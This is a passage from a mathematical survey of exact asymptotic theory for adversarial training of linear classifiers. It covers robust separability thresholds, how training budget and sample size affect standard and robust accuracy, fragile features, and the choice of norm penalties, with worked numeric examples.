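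They also observe that the trained weights become exactly zero at large budgets, where accuracy is no longer defined. The cutoff follows from the slope of the loss at θ = 0. Let x̄ be the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training points. Small weights in the direction of x̄ raise the average margin by ‖x̄‖₂ per unit of length, while an ℓ2 attack lowers it by ε_train. Zero is therefore the minimizer once ε_train ≥ ‖x̄‖₂, which in the limit means

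ε_train ≥ √(V² + 1/δ).

For V = 2 and δ = 5, budgets below 0.58 thus give zero training loss, budgets from 0.58 to 2.05 give finite nonzero weights, and budgets above 2.05 give zero weights.

The average x̄ is itself a classifier, the one linear discriminant analysis would choose if the classes were equally common and the noise were isotropic. Its cosine with the mean tends to V/√(V² + 1/δ), or 0.976 in this example. It reaches a standard accuracy of 97.5 percent and a robust accuracy of 92.7 percent at ε_test = 0.5, compared with 94.5 and 86.4 percent for the maximum-margin classifier. The maximum-margin direction depends on the points closest to the boundary, whereas averaging weights all points equally. With the logistic loss, adversarial training approaches the direction of x̄ as ε_train rises toward the cutoff, because the weights shrink and the loss becomes almost linear.

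Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that averaging is more robust than adversarial training in their ℓ2 comparison, which used the same budget in training and at test time. But under ℓ∞ attacks, adversarial training is more robust once the budget exceeds a level that depends on δ. Under ℓ1 attacks, the robust accuracy of averaging tends to zero because its largest weight is too big.

### Labels generated from a linear score

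The parallel theorem of Taheri and colleagues covers the two-Gaussian model and also labels that depend on a linear score ⟨x, θ₀⟩. In the logistic version, the label is +1 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−⟨x, θ₀⟩)). In the sign version, it is the sign of the score, without noise. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance and a true weight vector of length 1,

robust accuracy → Pr( mYS + αG > ε_test‖θ̂‖∗ ),

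where S is the score, Y the label generated from it, and G an independent standard Gaussian variable. As before, m is the component of the trained weights along the true direction, α is the length of the remainder, and the dual norm stands for its limit. The theorem's third scalar, w, is the amount ε_train‖θ̂‖∗ by which the training attack lowers every margin. Multiplying w by ε_test/ε_train gives the reduction at test time.

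Attacks lower accuracy more under this model because the inputs do not form two groups separated by a sparsely populated region. With sign labels, a classifier with ρ = 0.8 has a standard accuracy of 79.5 percent, which an ℓ2 attack with ε_test = 0.5 lowers to 55.6 percent. The same attack lowers the accuracy of even the true weights from 100 to 61.7 percent, since 38.3 percent of inputs lie within 0.5 of the true boundary.

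Taheri and colleagues also add a ridge penalty r‖θ‖₂² to the training objective. For r > 0 the minimizer is finite at every δ, so one theorem covers both sides of the separability threshold. On robustly separable data, as r goes to zero, the hinge-loss minimizer approaches the shortest weight vector with zero loss, which solves the maximum-margin problem that Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi analyze. Taheri and colleagues use the hinge loss with r = 0.0001 in their simulations, so below the threshold the two theories describe nearly the same classifier.

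Later papers extended these theorems. Tanner and colleagues derived exact equations for inputs with several types of features, and Vilucchio and colleagues described a similar result for labels that depend on a linear score of the input and attacks in general norms.

### Whether the conjectured threshold has a proof

Without the ridge penalty, the theorem of Taheri and colleagues applies only when the data are not robustly separable. They conjectured that linear-score labels also have a sharp threshold for robust separability, and that this threshold decreases as the budget grows. They also conjectured that their scalar problem has a solution exactly when δ is above the threshold. They left the proof to future work.

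For ℓ2 attacks and logistic labels, the threshold follows from the 2019 paper on maximum-margin classifiers, which predates the conjecture. Montanari and colleagues proved that the largest margin K converges to a limit that strictly increases with d/n and grows without bound. The data are robustly separable exactly when ε_train < K, so each positive budget has one sample ratio at which separability ends. With no signal, the limit of K satisfies δ · E[(K + g)₊²] = 1, which Elizabeth Gardner derived in 1988 and which gives the V = 0 column of the threshold table. The 2019 theorem allows correlated inputs and any label probability that varies continuously with the score, apart from some degenerate cases.

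The corresponding result for ℓ∞ attacks comes from Liang and Sur's *A Precise High-Dimensional Asymptotic Theory for Boosting and Minimum-ℓ1-Norm Interpolated Classifiers* (2020). They studied boosting, which combines many weak predictors, and proved that √d times the largest margin among weights with ‖θ‖₁ = 1 converges to a constant. Data are robustly separable under an ℓ∞ budget of ε/√d if this constant exceeds ε, and not if it is below ε. The theorem assumes uncorrelated inputs and true weights spread over many coordinates, and it applies below the ordinary separability threshold, which is about 2.3 samples per dimension in their logistic example. They state that the method also handles ℓq margins for q between 1 and 2, which correspond to ℓp attacks with p ≥ 2.

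Some of these results also hold for non-Gaussian inputs. In *Universality of max-margin classifiers*, Montanari, Ruan and colleagues (2023) proved that the ordinary separability threshold and the test error of the maximum-margin classifier depend only on the covariance of the features and their covariance with the labels. For ℓ2 attacks on robustly separable data, adversarial training leads to the same classifier, so its standard accuracy also depends only on these covariances.

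Neither margin theorem covers sign labels, because the label probability jumps from 0 to 1 at the boundary. Without an attack, such data are separable at every δ, since the true weights make no errors. With a fixed ℓ2 budget, the true weights no longer separate the data robustly once one training point lies within ε_train of the boundary, so a finite threshold is plausible. Both this threshold and the conjecture about when the scalar problem has a solution still seem to be unproven.

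## Binary classification: how the training budget and sample ratio change accuracy

The exact formulas give accuracy as a function of the training budget or the sample ratio. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi plot these curves for ℓ2, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, using the same budget for training and testing. Their simulations use d = 400 dimensions and average over 100 trials. The entries of the mean vector are Gaussian with variance 1/d, so its length V is close to 1. Taheri and colleagues vary the training and test budgets separately. They mostly use ℓ∞ attacks and the hinge loss, in 200 dimensions with 20 runs.

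Standard accuracy depends only on the direction of the weights, so a standard accuracy curve shows how the training budget turns the weights toward or away from the mean.

### ℓ2 attacks

As long as the data are robustly separable, the training budget does not affect the maximum-margin direction, so standard accuracy stays flat. Once the budget is too large for robust separation, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that standard accuracy rises with the budget at every sample ratio δ they plot. In regression, however, a large enough budget makes standard accuracy worse.

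Accuracy rises because the classifier turns away from the maximum-margin direction and toward x̄, the average of yᵢxᵢ. This average weights all training points equally, which cancels much of their noise.

Formulas already given fix both ends of the curve. For V = 2, the logistic loss and a test budget of 0.5, they are:

| Sample ratio δ | Flat up to a budget of | Standard, robust accuracy on the flat part | Weights vanish at a budget of | Standard, robust accuracy just before |
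|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.42 | 93.0%, 83.6% | 2.24 | 96.3%, 90.1% |
| 2 | 1.02 | 93.8%, 85.1% | 2.12 | 97.0%, 91.7% |
| 5 | 0.58 | 94.5%, 86.4% | 2.05 | 97.5%, 92.7% |

A learner with no prior knowledge of the mean's direction cannot do better than x̄. This explains why Taheri and colleagues found that, for ℓ2 attacks, more aggressive training always improved robust accuracy.

If the test budget rises along with the training budget, robust accuracy still falls. Robust accuracy equals Φ(Vρ − ε), where ρ is the cosine between the weights and the mean. At δ = 5, Vρ increases by only 0.35 over the whole rising part of the curve, while ε grows by almost 1.5.

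### ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks

Under ℓ∞ attacks, standard accuracy falls, rises, then falls again as the training budget grows. The first fall happens while the data are robustly separable. As the budget approaches the largest value that allows separation, the weights turn toward the direction with the largest margin per unit of ‖θ‖₁. That direction has many zero weights, and each one discards some signal because the mean is spread over all coordinates.

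Past the separability limit, the classifier starts to average over more training points, as with ℓ2 attacks, and accuracy recovers. But the penalty on ‖θ‖₁ keeps growing and removes the coordinates where the mean is small. Eventually this lowers accuracy more than the averaging raises it, and accuracy falls without recovering. The turning point depends on δ. At δ = 0.5, the data stay separable over the whole plotted range, so only the first fall in accuracy appears.

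With unlimited data there is no noise to average out, so only the last stage remains, in which standard accuracy falls as the training budget grows. For V = 1 and a mean with Gaussian entries, standard accuracy is 84.1 percent without adversarial training. It falls to 83.0, 79.3 and 66.4 percent at training budgets of 0.5/√d, 1/√d and 2/√d.

In the separable regime, robust accuracy falls almost linearly as the training budget grows. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi find that beyond this regime, accuracy rises again for a while at some sample ratios, even though the test attack also gets stronger, because the classifier's direction improves faster than the attack grows.

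Taheri and colleagues report that the training budget hardly affects standard accuracy when δ is very small. This fits the same explanation, because with so few points the data remain separable at budgets far above those they plot. Moderate adversarial training improves standard accuracy at larger δ but reduces it at very large δ.

For ℓ1 attacks, standard accuracy also falls, rises and then falls again. The dual norm is the largest absolute weight, so the attack penalty limits the large weights without shrinking the small ones. Near the budget at which the weights vanish, all of them have almost the same size, and only their signs carry information. Even with unlimited data, such a classifier reaches only 78.8 percent accuracy in the example above. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi used a convex solver for these simulations because gradient descent changes only the largest weight at each step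 and converges extremely slowly.

Taheri and colleagues found that, with noise-free sign labels, adversarial training did not noticeably improve robust accuracy at a fixed sample ratio δ, but more data did.

### The best classifier for known class means

A learner who knew the class means would have no estimation error. For two equally common Gaussian classes with isotropic noise of unit variance, Arjun Bhagoji, Daniel Cullina and Prateek Mittal showed in 2019 that the best possible robust accuracy is

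Φ( min { ‖μ − z‖₂ : ‖z‖ ≤ ε_test } ).

The attacker shifts one class mean by z and the other by −z, bringing them as close together as the budget allows. No classifier, linear or nonlinear, is more robust than the linear one whose weight vector points along the shifted mean, μ − z.

Under ℓ2 attacks, μ − z points in the same direction as μ but is shorter, so the most accurate classifier is also the most robust. Under ℓ∞ attacks, μ − z is the soft-thresholded mean, the vector of shrunken entries from the earlier ℓ∞ example. For V = 1 and Gaussian entries, the best robust accuracy is 74.1 percent at a test budget of 0.5/√d and 66.7 percent at 0.9/√d. Taheri and colleagues vary the training budget at these two test budgets.

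Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, extended the ℓ2 result to classes of unequal size. Let π be the share of the positive class. For ε_test below V, an optimal robust classifier predicts the sign of

(1 − ε_test/V)⟨x, μ⟩ − ½ ln((1 − π)/π).

The proof uses the fact that, among all sets with a given Gaussian probability, half-spaces gain the least probability when they expand by ε. An attack effectively expands the region where the classifier errs, so flat boundaries are best. With a flat boundary, the attack only brings the means closer together, which leaves an ordinary classification problem with a weaker signal.

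Class proportions matter more when the signal is weaker, which creates a tradeoff between standard and robust accuracy that balanced classes do not have. With V = 1, π = 0.2 and ε_test = 0.5, the classifier with the highest standard accuracy reaches 88.8 percent, but its robust accuracy is 79.2 percent, below the 80 percent achieved by always predicting the larger class. The most robust classifier moves the boundary toward the smaller class, which gives 86.3 percent standard accuracy and 81.4 percent robust accuracy. The exact theorems for adversarial training do not capture this effect because their classifiers have no intercept and cannot shift the boundary.

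For three Gaussian classes on a line, Dobriban and colleagues found that a tiny change in the class proportions can make the best decision boundaries jump. An attack can move any point out of a middle region narrower than 2ε_test, so removing that region improves accuracy under attack.

### Why the best training budget exceeds the test budget

In their ℓ∞ simulations, Taheri and colleagues found that the training budget giving the highest robust accuracy is typically larger than the test budget and falls as δ grows.

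With unlimited data, the best training budget for ℓ∞ attacks equals the test budget. The average loss then depends on θ only through the mean attacked margin, ⟨μ, θ⟩ − ε_train‖θ‖₁, and the length ‖θ‖₂. Among weights of a given length, the average of any decreasing loss is lowest where the mean attacked margin is largest, which is in the direction of μ soft-thresholded at ε_train. This direction gives the best robust classifier when ε_train = ε_test. For ℓ2 attacks, the direction is μ at every training budget below V, and Taheri and colleagues prove for the exponential loss that all such budgets reach the best possible robust accuracy.

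With finite data, a simplified version of adversarial training shows what changes. Replace the loss by minus the margin and add a ridge penalty. The minimizer is then proportional to x̄, soft-thresholded at ε_train. (The hinge loss gives the same direction if the ridge penalty is strong enough to keep almost all margins below 1.) For V = 1, the entries of √d·μ have variance 1 and those of √d·x̄ have variance 1 + 1/δ, since noise makes them too large on average. If the entries of μ look Gaussian, the best estimate of μ is x̄ multiplied by δ/(1 + δ), and the most robust classifier soft-thresholds this estimate at ε_test. Thresholding x̄ itself at a higher level gives the same direction:

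best ε_train = ε_test · (1 + 1/δ).

For ε_test = 0.5, with all budgets divided by √d as before, this gives:

| Sample ratio δ | Best training budget | Robust accuracy at that budget | Robust accuracy with ε_train = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 60.2% | 58.8% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 68.2% | 68.0% |
| 10 | 0.55 | 72.7% | 72.7% |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 74.1% | 74.1% |

The third column also gives the highest robust accuracy that any linear classifier can reach from the same data if the learner knows only the length of the mean and that its entries look Gaussian. The shortfall from 74.1 percent therefore comes from not knowing the mean, and it shrinks from 14 points at δ = 0.5 to 6 at δ = 2 and 1.4 at δ = 10. Choosing the wrong training budget reduces accuracy by much less in this example.

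Taheri and colleagues use the hinge loss with a very weak ridge penalty. This setup does not weight all points equally, so its best training budgets need not match this formula. In their simulations, robust accuracy also approaches the known-mean optimum as δ grows. They leave open which loss function and training budget are best at a given δ.

Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, study the same shortfall for balanced classes. They prove a lower bound on any estimator's worst-case shortfall relative to the best robust classifier, and give an estimator that matches the bound.

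### Why there is no double descent

In both groups' simulations, test accuracy always improves as δ grows. Taheri and colleagues see error drop sharply a second time just above the separability threshold, but without a peak before the drop.

The peak in regression comes from very large weights. A classifier's weights also grow without bound as δ falls toward the separability threshold, but multiplying all the weights by a positive constant doesn't change the predicted labels. The direction of the weights approaches the maximum-margin direction, which still gives a reasonable classifier.

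The decreasing loss is essential here. For V = 2, fitting the labels +1 and −1 by least squares, without accounting for the attack, gives a limiting standard accuracy of 96.0 percent at δ = 5, 70.7 percent at δ = 1.1 and 50 percent at δ = 1. At δ = 0.5, the exact fit with the smallest norm reaches 87.6 percent. The squared loss penalizes any margin other than 1, and near δ = 1 the margins can all equal 1 only if the model fits noise. The logistic and hinge losses are small for any margin that is large enough.

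The data model also matters. Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi note that earlier work found double descent in classification without attacks when the learner sees only some of the relevant inputs. They say their theory could cover that case but do not pursue it.

### When more data hurts

Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020), in *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied two Gaussian classes with ℓ∞ attacks and the linear loss −y⟨x, θ⟩. This loss has no lower bound, so they limit each weight to the range from −W to W. They measure the loss on unperturbed test data and describe three regimes:

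- Under a weak attack, with ε_train below a certain fraction of the smallest entry of μ, more data always lowers the test loss.
- Under a medium attack, with ε_train just below the entries of μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again as data are added.
- Under a strong attack, with ε_train at least as large as every entry of μ, the loss rises with every new sample beyond some point.

The theorem relies on a closed-form solution that sets each weight to W · sign(uⱼ − ε_train · sign(uⱼ)), where uⱼ is the j-th entry of x̄. This is correct when |uⱼ| exceeds ε_train. When |uⱼ| is smaller, the formula gives the weight the wrong sign, and a weight of zero has a lower training loss. For example, with uⱼ = 0.5 and ε_train = W = 1, the worst-case loss is 1.5 for the formula's weight and 0 for a zero weight.

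With the correct solution, the medium regime disappears: the test loss falls with more data whenever ε_train is below every entry of μ. The strong regime remains when ε_train exceeds every entry. Take one dimension with μ = 1 and noise of standard deviation 2, as in the simulations of Min and colleagues, and let ε_train = 1.2 and W = 1:

| Training points | Loss on clean test data | Loss under attack, ε_test = 1.2 |
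|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.32 | 0.39 |
| 4 | −0.41 | 0.11 |
| 100 | −0.16 | 0.03 |
| 400 | −0.02 | 0.005 |

More data make it clearer that the signal is weaker than the attack, so the learner sets the weight to zero more often. This is the right response to the attack, and the loss under attack falls throughout, but performance on clean data gets worse.

Min and colleagues also ran experiments that do not depend on the closed form. They trained a one-dimensional classifier with an adjustable cutoff to minimize errors under attack, with μ and the noise level both set to 1. As the training set grew, the clean error fell for budgets up to 0.5, rose and then fell for budgets between 0.7 and 1, and kept rising for larger budgets. For a support vector machine in two dimensions with mean (1, 1), more data already raised the clean test loss at a budget of 0.7.

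The same effect occurs in the exact theory. In the earlier regression example with a training budget of 0.75, going from δ = 2 to unlimited data raises the standard risk and lowers the adversarial risk. In classification, the soft-thresholded average with a training budget of 2/√d has a standard accuracy of 67.0 percent at δ = 0.5, 67.9 percent at δ = 2 and 66.4 percent with unlimited data. But a test attack of that size leaves even the best classifier with a robust accuracy of only 54 percent. At the more moderate budgets in the plots of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi and those of Taheri and colleagues, more data raises accuracy by reducing noise in the weights more than it lowers accuracy by moving them toward the robust optimum.

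## Data covariance, attack norm and choice of regularizer

Most of the classification results so far assume that every input coordinate has the same variance. With unequal variances, a feature can predict the label very well and still be easy to attack.

### A predictive but fragile feature

Take two equally common classes with means (1, 0.3) and (−1, −0.3). The two features have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, and an attacker can shift each feature by up to 0.25. For noise with covariance Σ, the accuracy formulas of Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi keep their form, with √(θᵀΣθ) in place of ‖θ‖₂:

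robust accuracy = Φ( (⟨μ, θ⟩ − ε_test‖θ‖∗) / √(θᵀΣθ) ).

Setting ε_test to zero gives the standard accuracy. For this example, the results are:

| Weights | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 84.1% | 77.3% |
| Second feature only | 99.9% | 69.1% |
| (1, 30), the most accurate | 99.9% | 76.2% |
| (0.75, 5), the most robust | 99.4% | 81.6% |

The second feature has a mean of only 0.3, but its noise is so low that this is three standard deviations from zero. It therefore predicts the label almost perfectly. The attack reduces its mean to 0.05, or half a standard deviation. The first feature predicts less well but loses only a quarter of its mean.

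The most accurate classifier weights each feature by its mean divided by its noise variance, which gives 1/1 = 1 for the first feature and 0.3/0.01 = 30 for the second. The most robust classifier uses the means after the attack instead, which gives 0.75/1 = 0.75 and 0.05/0.01 = 5. The second feature's weight relative to the first therefore falls from 30 to about 6.7.

The tradeoff is mild at this budget, where giving up half a point of standard accuracy adds more than five points of robust accuracy. At a budget of 0.3, the attacker can cancel the second feature's mean completely, so the most robust classifier ignores that feature. Compared with the weights (1, 30), this classifier raises robust accuracy from 58.8 to 75.8 percent but lowers standard accuracy from 99.9 to 84.1 percent. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because both classifiers are already the best possible for known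 class means.

### Unequal variances in the exact theorems

Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi extend their theorems for finite data to unequal variances, provided that the mean μ is an eigenvector of the noise covariance Σ, so that Σμ = a²μ for some number a. The separability threshold and the limiting accuracies follow from scalar problems much like the earlier ones.

The condition excludes the example above, where Σμ = (1, 0.003). For ℓ2 attacks with a budget below V, the length of μ, it also excludes any conflict between accuracy on clean and attacked data, because weights along μ maximize both, at Φ(V/a) and Φ((V − ε_test)/a). These theorems therefore show how the covariance affects estimation from finite data, but not how a fragile feature affects accuracy under ℓ2 attacks.

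The theorems of Taheri and colleagues have no such condition and require only that the eigenvalues of the covariance stay between two positive constants. For ℓ∞ attacks, the main theorem assumes uncorrelated features with possibly different variances, and an appendix treats general covariance. All the plots in the main text use equal variances, so they do not show the effect of a more general covariance.

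The formula that Taheri and colleagues print for ℓ2 attacks also seems incomplete, because it does not depend on how the true weights θ₀ are distributed over the principal directions of the inputs. It can be correct only if θ₀ has, on average, the same squared component along high- and low-variance directions. Their assumptions do specify this distribution, so their method can handle the general case.

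### The block feature model

Tanner and colleagues designed a model to study features that differ in predictive value and fragility. The inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, and the label is the sign of a linear score ⟨x, θ₀⟩ plus noise. The coordinates fall into a few large blocks. All coordinates in a block have the same variance, typical size of true weight and exposure to the attack.

A positive definite matrix A describes the shape of the attack. The attacker may choose any Δ with

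ΔᵀA⁻¹Δ ≤ ε_test²,

which allows larger shifts along some directions than others. If A is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, for example, the attacker can shift the first coordinate twice as far as the second. The dual norm is √(θᵀAθ). A second matrix D describes the perturbations the learner simulates in training, so the worst-case training loss becomes L(y⟨x, θ⟩ − ε_train√(θᵀDθ)). Tanner and colleagues call D the defense matrix.

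Rescaling the coordinates would turn any such attack into an ordinary ℓ2 attack on inputs with a different covariance. Allowing the attack and the defense to have different shapes is new, and it lets the learner protect some features more than others.

Tanner and colleagues measure the usefulness of a set of features by the average margin the true weights achieve with them, and their robustness by the average margin that remains after the attack. A feature with low variance and a large true weight can be useful but not robust, like the second feature in the example above.

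### The limiting equations

In the proportional limit, the accuracies depend on two numbers. One is the correlation c between the trained model's score and the noisy true score that determines the label. The other is

u = √( θ̂ᵀAθ̂ / θ̂ᵀΣθ̂ ),

where Σ is now the covariance of the inputs. An attack with budget ε_test moves the trained score by ε_test·u standard deviations. The formulas of Tanner and colleagues are equivalent to

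robust accuracy → Pr( c|Z| + √(1 − c²)·G > ε_test·u ),

with independent standard Gaussian variables Z and G. Without an attack, this equals 1 − arccos(c)/π.

At a fixed u, a higher correlation c widens the gap between standard and robust accuracy, because more points are classified correctly without an attack and can be misclassified under one. A higher c still raises robust accuracy. A tradeoff arises only when the weights that lower u also lower c.

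Eight self-consistent equations determine c and u. Four involve the loss, the training budget and the label noise, and the other four involve the matrices. Tanner and colleagues prove them with approximate message passing and also derive them with the replica method. Their simulations in 1,000 dimensions, averaged over 20 runs, agree well with the predictions.

The four matrix equations have a simple interpretation. For the purpose of computing c and u, the trained weight of coordinate j behaves like

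θ̂ⱼ = (a·vⱼ·θ₀ⱼ + b·√vⱼ·gⱼ) / (λ + s·vⱼ + p·Dⱼ),

where vⱼ is the coordinate's variance, λ the ridge penalty and gⱼ a standard Gaussian variable. The constants a, b, s and p are the same for all coordinates, and p is zero without adversarial training. The first term in the numerator is signal and the second is noise from the training sample. In the denominator, adversarial training acts like an additional ridge penalty p·Dⱼ. With unlimited data and λ = 0, only the signal remains, and the weights have the same ridge form as in regression with correlated inputs.

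### Where tradeoffs arise

When there is a single block and data is plentiful, adversarial training with a uniform defense shrinks all weights by the same factor, which does not change the predicted labels. Tanner and colleagues prove that, as δ grows, standard and robust accuracy each approach a limit that is the same for every training budget, except budgets so large that all the weights become zero. The differences between budgets are at most of order 1/δ. In this model, adversarial training can therefore affect accuracy in the limit of large δ only if there are several types of features.

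Two blocks of equal size are enough. Suppose one has 25 times the variance of the other, the true weights are equally large in both, and there is no label noise. Scale the inputs so that the average variance is 1, and let an attacker use a uniform ℓ2 attack with ε_test = 0.2. The low-variance block is the fragile one, because it adds little to the score but as much to ‖θ‖₂ as the other block. Reducing its weights has this effect:

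| Share of the fragile block's weights kept | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (true weights) | 100% | 84.1% |
| 50% | 96.9% | 87.1% |
| 30% | 95.6% | 87.3% |
| 0% | 93.7% | 86.4% |

Dropping the fragile block entirely goes too far, since its signal is still worth something under attack.

The tradeoff depends on whether the attacked directions carry any signal. Tanner and colleagues simulated attacks concentrated on directions that are, on average, orthogonal to θ₀, with 100 samples per dimension. A large enough training budget then closed the gap between standard and robust accuracy without reducing accuracy. This happens because, by the weight formula, the trained weight is pure noise where θ₀ⱼ is zero, so removing it does no harm. When the attack was strongest along θ₀, robust accuracy peaked at one intermediate training budget, which the learner would have to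 find by validation.

### Which features to defend

In simulations with block variances of 5 and 0.2, Tanner and colleagues compared three defenses: one stronger on the robust block, one uniform and one stronger on the fragile block. With plentiful data, more protection for the fragile block reduced standard accuracy and narrowed the gap between standard and robust accuracy. The last two rows of the table suggest that robust accuracy could rise or fall as a result.

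They also state a formal result about shifting the defense from one block to the other, but its signs are inconsistent. According to the published version, a shift toward the robust block lowers standard accuracy, narrows the gap between standard and robust accuracy, and always raises robust accuracy if the test budget is small enough. The weight formula implies that such a shift has the opposite effect. Also, robust accuracy approaches standard accuracy as the test budget goes to zero, so a change that lowers standard accuracy cannot raise robust accuracy in that limit.

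They conclude that a uniform defense is a good default because it already protects the fragile features most. In the weight formula, shrinkage depends on the ratio of p·Dⱼ to s·vⱼ. Suppose this ratio is 0.1 in the robust block, which has variance 5. Under a uniform defense, it is then 2.5 in the fragile block, which has variance 0.2. If λ is negligible, training keeps 91 percent of the weights in the robust block and 29 percent in the fragile one. Doubling the defense on the robust block would still leave 83 percent of its weights.

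Tanner and colleagues tested the idea on two image data sets, CIFAR-10 and FashionMNIST, using linear classifiers on the principal components of the images. For a classifier trained without attacks to separate two CIFAR-10 classes, an attack on all components lowered accuracy by 4.2 points. An attack on only the fragile components lowered it by the same amount, and an attack on only the robust components lowered it by less than 0.1 point. This is weak evidence that real images have fragile features of the kind in the model, because they chose the cutoff between the two groups by hand so that attacking the fragile components would cause most of the drop in accuracy.

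The comparison of defenses does not depend on that cutoff. On CIFAR-10, a uniform defense raised standard accuracy from 77.8 to 80.5 percent, and one inversely proportional to each component's variance did almost as well. A defense proportional to the variance reached only 77.9 percent. On FashionMNIST, the three defenses differed by less than 0.1 percentage points in standard accuracy.

A ridge penalty cannot fully substitute for adversarial training in this model. Tanner and colleagues tuned λ for the best standard accuracy, and the result still depended on ε_train. For small ε_train, they approximate adversarial training by ordinary training with two penalties, one proportional to √(θᵀDθ) and the other to θᵀDθ.

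### Choosing the norm to penalize

Tanner and colleagues use only ridge penalties. In their 2024 paper on regularization, Vilucchio and colleagues add a penalty λ‖θ‖_r^r to the adversarial training loss and ask which r gives the highest robust accuracy. The inputs are uncorrelated Gaussians, the labels depend on a linear score, and the attacker uses the same ℓp budget in training and testing. They prove the limiting equations with the convex Gaussian min-max theorem.

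In the limit, each trained weight solves a one-dimensional problem:

minimize over w: (s/2)(w − h)² + λ|w|^r + p|w|^q.

Here h is a noisy version of the true weight, q is the exponent of the dual norm, and s and p are constants with the same roles as before. The attack and the regularizer contribute separate penalties. If r = q, they combine into a single penalty of strength λ + p.

For ℓ∞ attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues compare ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ3 penalties, each with its best λ. The ℓ1 penalty, which uses the dual norm, gives the highest robust accuracy when the attack budget is large and data is scarce. With small budgets or more data, its advantage over ℓ2 disappears or reverses. At one sample per dimension, the best exponent for the penalty moves smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grows. For other attack norms, calculations at δ = 0.1 show the best exponent also moving toward that of the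 dual norm.

They find the same pattern for matrix-weighted attacks on two equal blocks. A penalty proportional to θᵀAθ, the square of the dual norm, gives higher robust accuracy than a ridge penalty or one that protects the wrong block. The differences grow with the attack budget.

### Why scarce data favor the dual norm

Part of the ℓ1 penalty's advantage comes from sparsity. An ℓ∞ attack with budget ε/√d shifts the score by ε‖θ̂‖₁/(√d‖θ̂‖₂) standard deviations. If the weights are spread over all coordinates and look Gaussian, this shift is about 0.8ε regardless of sample size. With an ℓ1 penalty, fewer weights are nonzero as data become scarce, and the shift goes to zero. Vilucchio and colleagues observe numerically that the ℓ1 penalty is the only one for which the gap between standard and robust accuracy vanishes as δ goes to zero.

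In that limit, however, all these classifiers do no better than chance. At the attack budget of ε = 0.2, robust accuracy tends to 50 percent with the ℓ1 penalty and to about 44 percent with dense weights. The sparse classifier's only advantage there is that an attack cannot push its accuracy below chance.

The earlier example of the soft-thresholded average x̄, whose best threshold is ε_test(1 + 1/δ), shows what happens at moderate sample ratios. Adding an ℓ1 penalty of strength λ raises the threshold from ε_train to ε_train + λ. If ε_train = ε_test, the best penalty is therefore

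λ = ε_test/δ,

with budgets and λ all divided by √d. It grows with the budget and shrinks as data accumulate, which matches the pattern that Vilucchio and colleagues found. For V = 1, ε_test = 0.9 and a mean whose entries look Gaussian, the robust accuracies are:

| Sample ratio δ | Ridge penalty only | With the best ℓ1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50.2% | 54.6% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 61.1% |
| 10 | 65.3% | 65.3% |

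The largest gain, 4.4 points, again occurs where the classifier is only slightly better than chance. At ε_test = 0.5, the corresponding gain is 1.4 points.

In this simplified case, a larger training budget would have exactly the same effect as the ℓ1 penalty. With other losses the two are not equivalent, because the training budget also changes how much each training point counts. But Vilucchio and colleagues keep the training budget equal to the test budget, so a larger training budget may also provide some of the benefit they attribute to the dual norm.

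### What the Rademacher bounds add

The exact equations give accuracies but no simple reason why one penalty beats another. Vilucchio and colleagues therefore also derive bounds from Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the models in a class can fit labels chosen by coin flips. A class that fits random labels well can also do much better on its training data than on test data. For any input distribution, the complexity under attack is at most the sum of two terms. One bounds the complexity without an attack. The other is

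(ε / 2√n) · (largest dual norm ‖θ‖∗ in the class).

A penalty that keeps the dual norm small therefore limits how much the attack can widen the gap between training and test performance, and this matters more as ε grows. By the same reasoning, the suitable penalty for matrix-weighted attacks is θᵀAθ.

The bounds do not determine when the dual norm is the better regularizer. With one sample per dimension, unit-variance inputs and weights of length at most 1, the bound on the test error exceeds 2 even without an attack, although an error rate cannot exceed 1.

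To compare two penalties, the classes they define must also both contain a good classifier. Under ℓ∞ attacks, the attack term is proportional to ‖θ‖₁, which can be as large as √d when the weights have Euclidean length at most 1. If the true weights have length 1 and look Gaussian, an ℓ1 limit that still allows them must be about 0.8√d, which reduces the attack term by only 20 percent. If the true weights are sparse, the reduction can be much larger.

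### Regularization without a penalty

Without an explicit penalty, gradient descent on robustly separable data still approaches the maximum-margin direction, which comes from minimizing the Euclidean norm even under ℓ∞ attacks. Earlier proofs for adversarial training required step sizes that shrink exponentially with √d. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* proves the result for the logistic loss and any constant step size, so larger steps do not make gradient descent minimize the ℓ1 norm instead. Minimizing the ℓ1 norm, which is the dual norm for ℓ∞ attacks, requires an explicit penalty or a different algorithm.

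Convergence to this direction is very slow. After t steps, the distance from the limiting direction is at most of order ln ln t / ln t, and a two-point data set shows that this rate cannot be improved. In that example, the distance would still be roughly 0.2 after a million steps. The loss can also fall slowly. For any attack radius and any number of steps, there is a separable data set on which the loss remains above a positive constant that depends only on the radius. Training that stops after a realistic number of steps may therefore end far from the maximum-margin classifier in the exact theorems.

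### Attacks that leave the true score unchanged

Robust accuracy also counts attacks that change the correct answer. When a classifier uses the true weights, every successful attack moves a point across the true boundary, so it is debatable whether the classifier has made a mistake. Tanner and colleagues considered an error measure that excludes such attacks. Vilucchio and colleagues (2025) develop the idea for linear classifiers, calling an attack consistent if it flips the model's prediction without changing the true score ⟨x, θ₀⟩.

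A consistent attack has to be orthogonal to θ₀, so it can exploit only the part of the trained weights that differs from a multiple of θ₀. Let r be the smallest dual norm of θ̂ − kθ₀ over all numbers k. For Gaussian inputs with mean zero and covariance Σ, the share of inputs that have a consistent attack is

2Φ( ε_test·r / √(θ̂ᵀΣθ̂) ) − 1.

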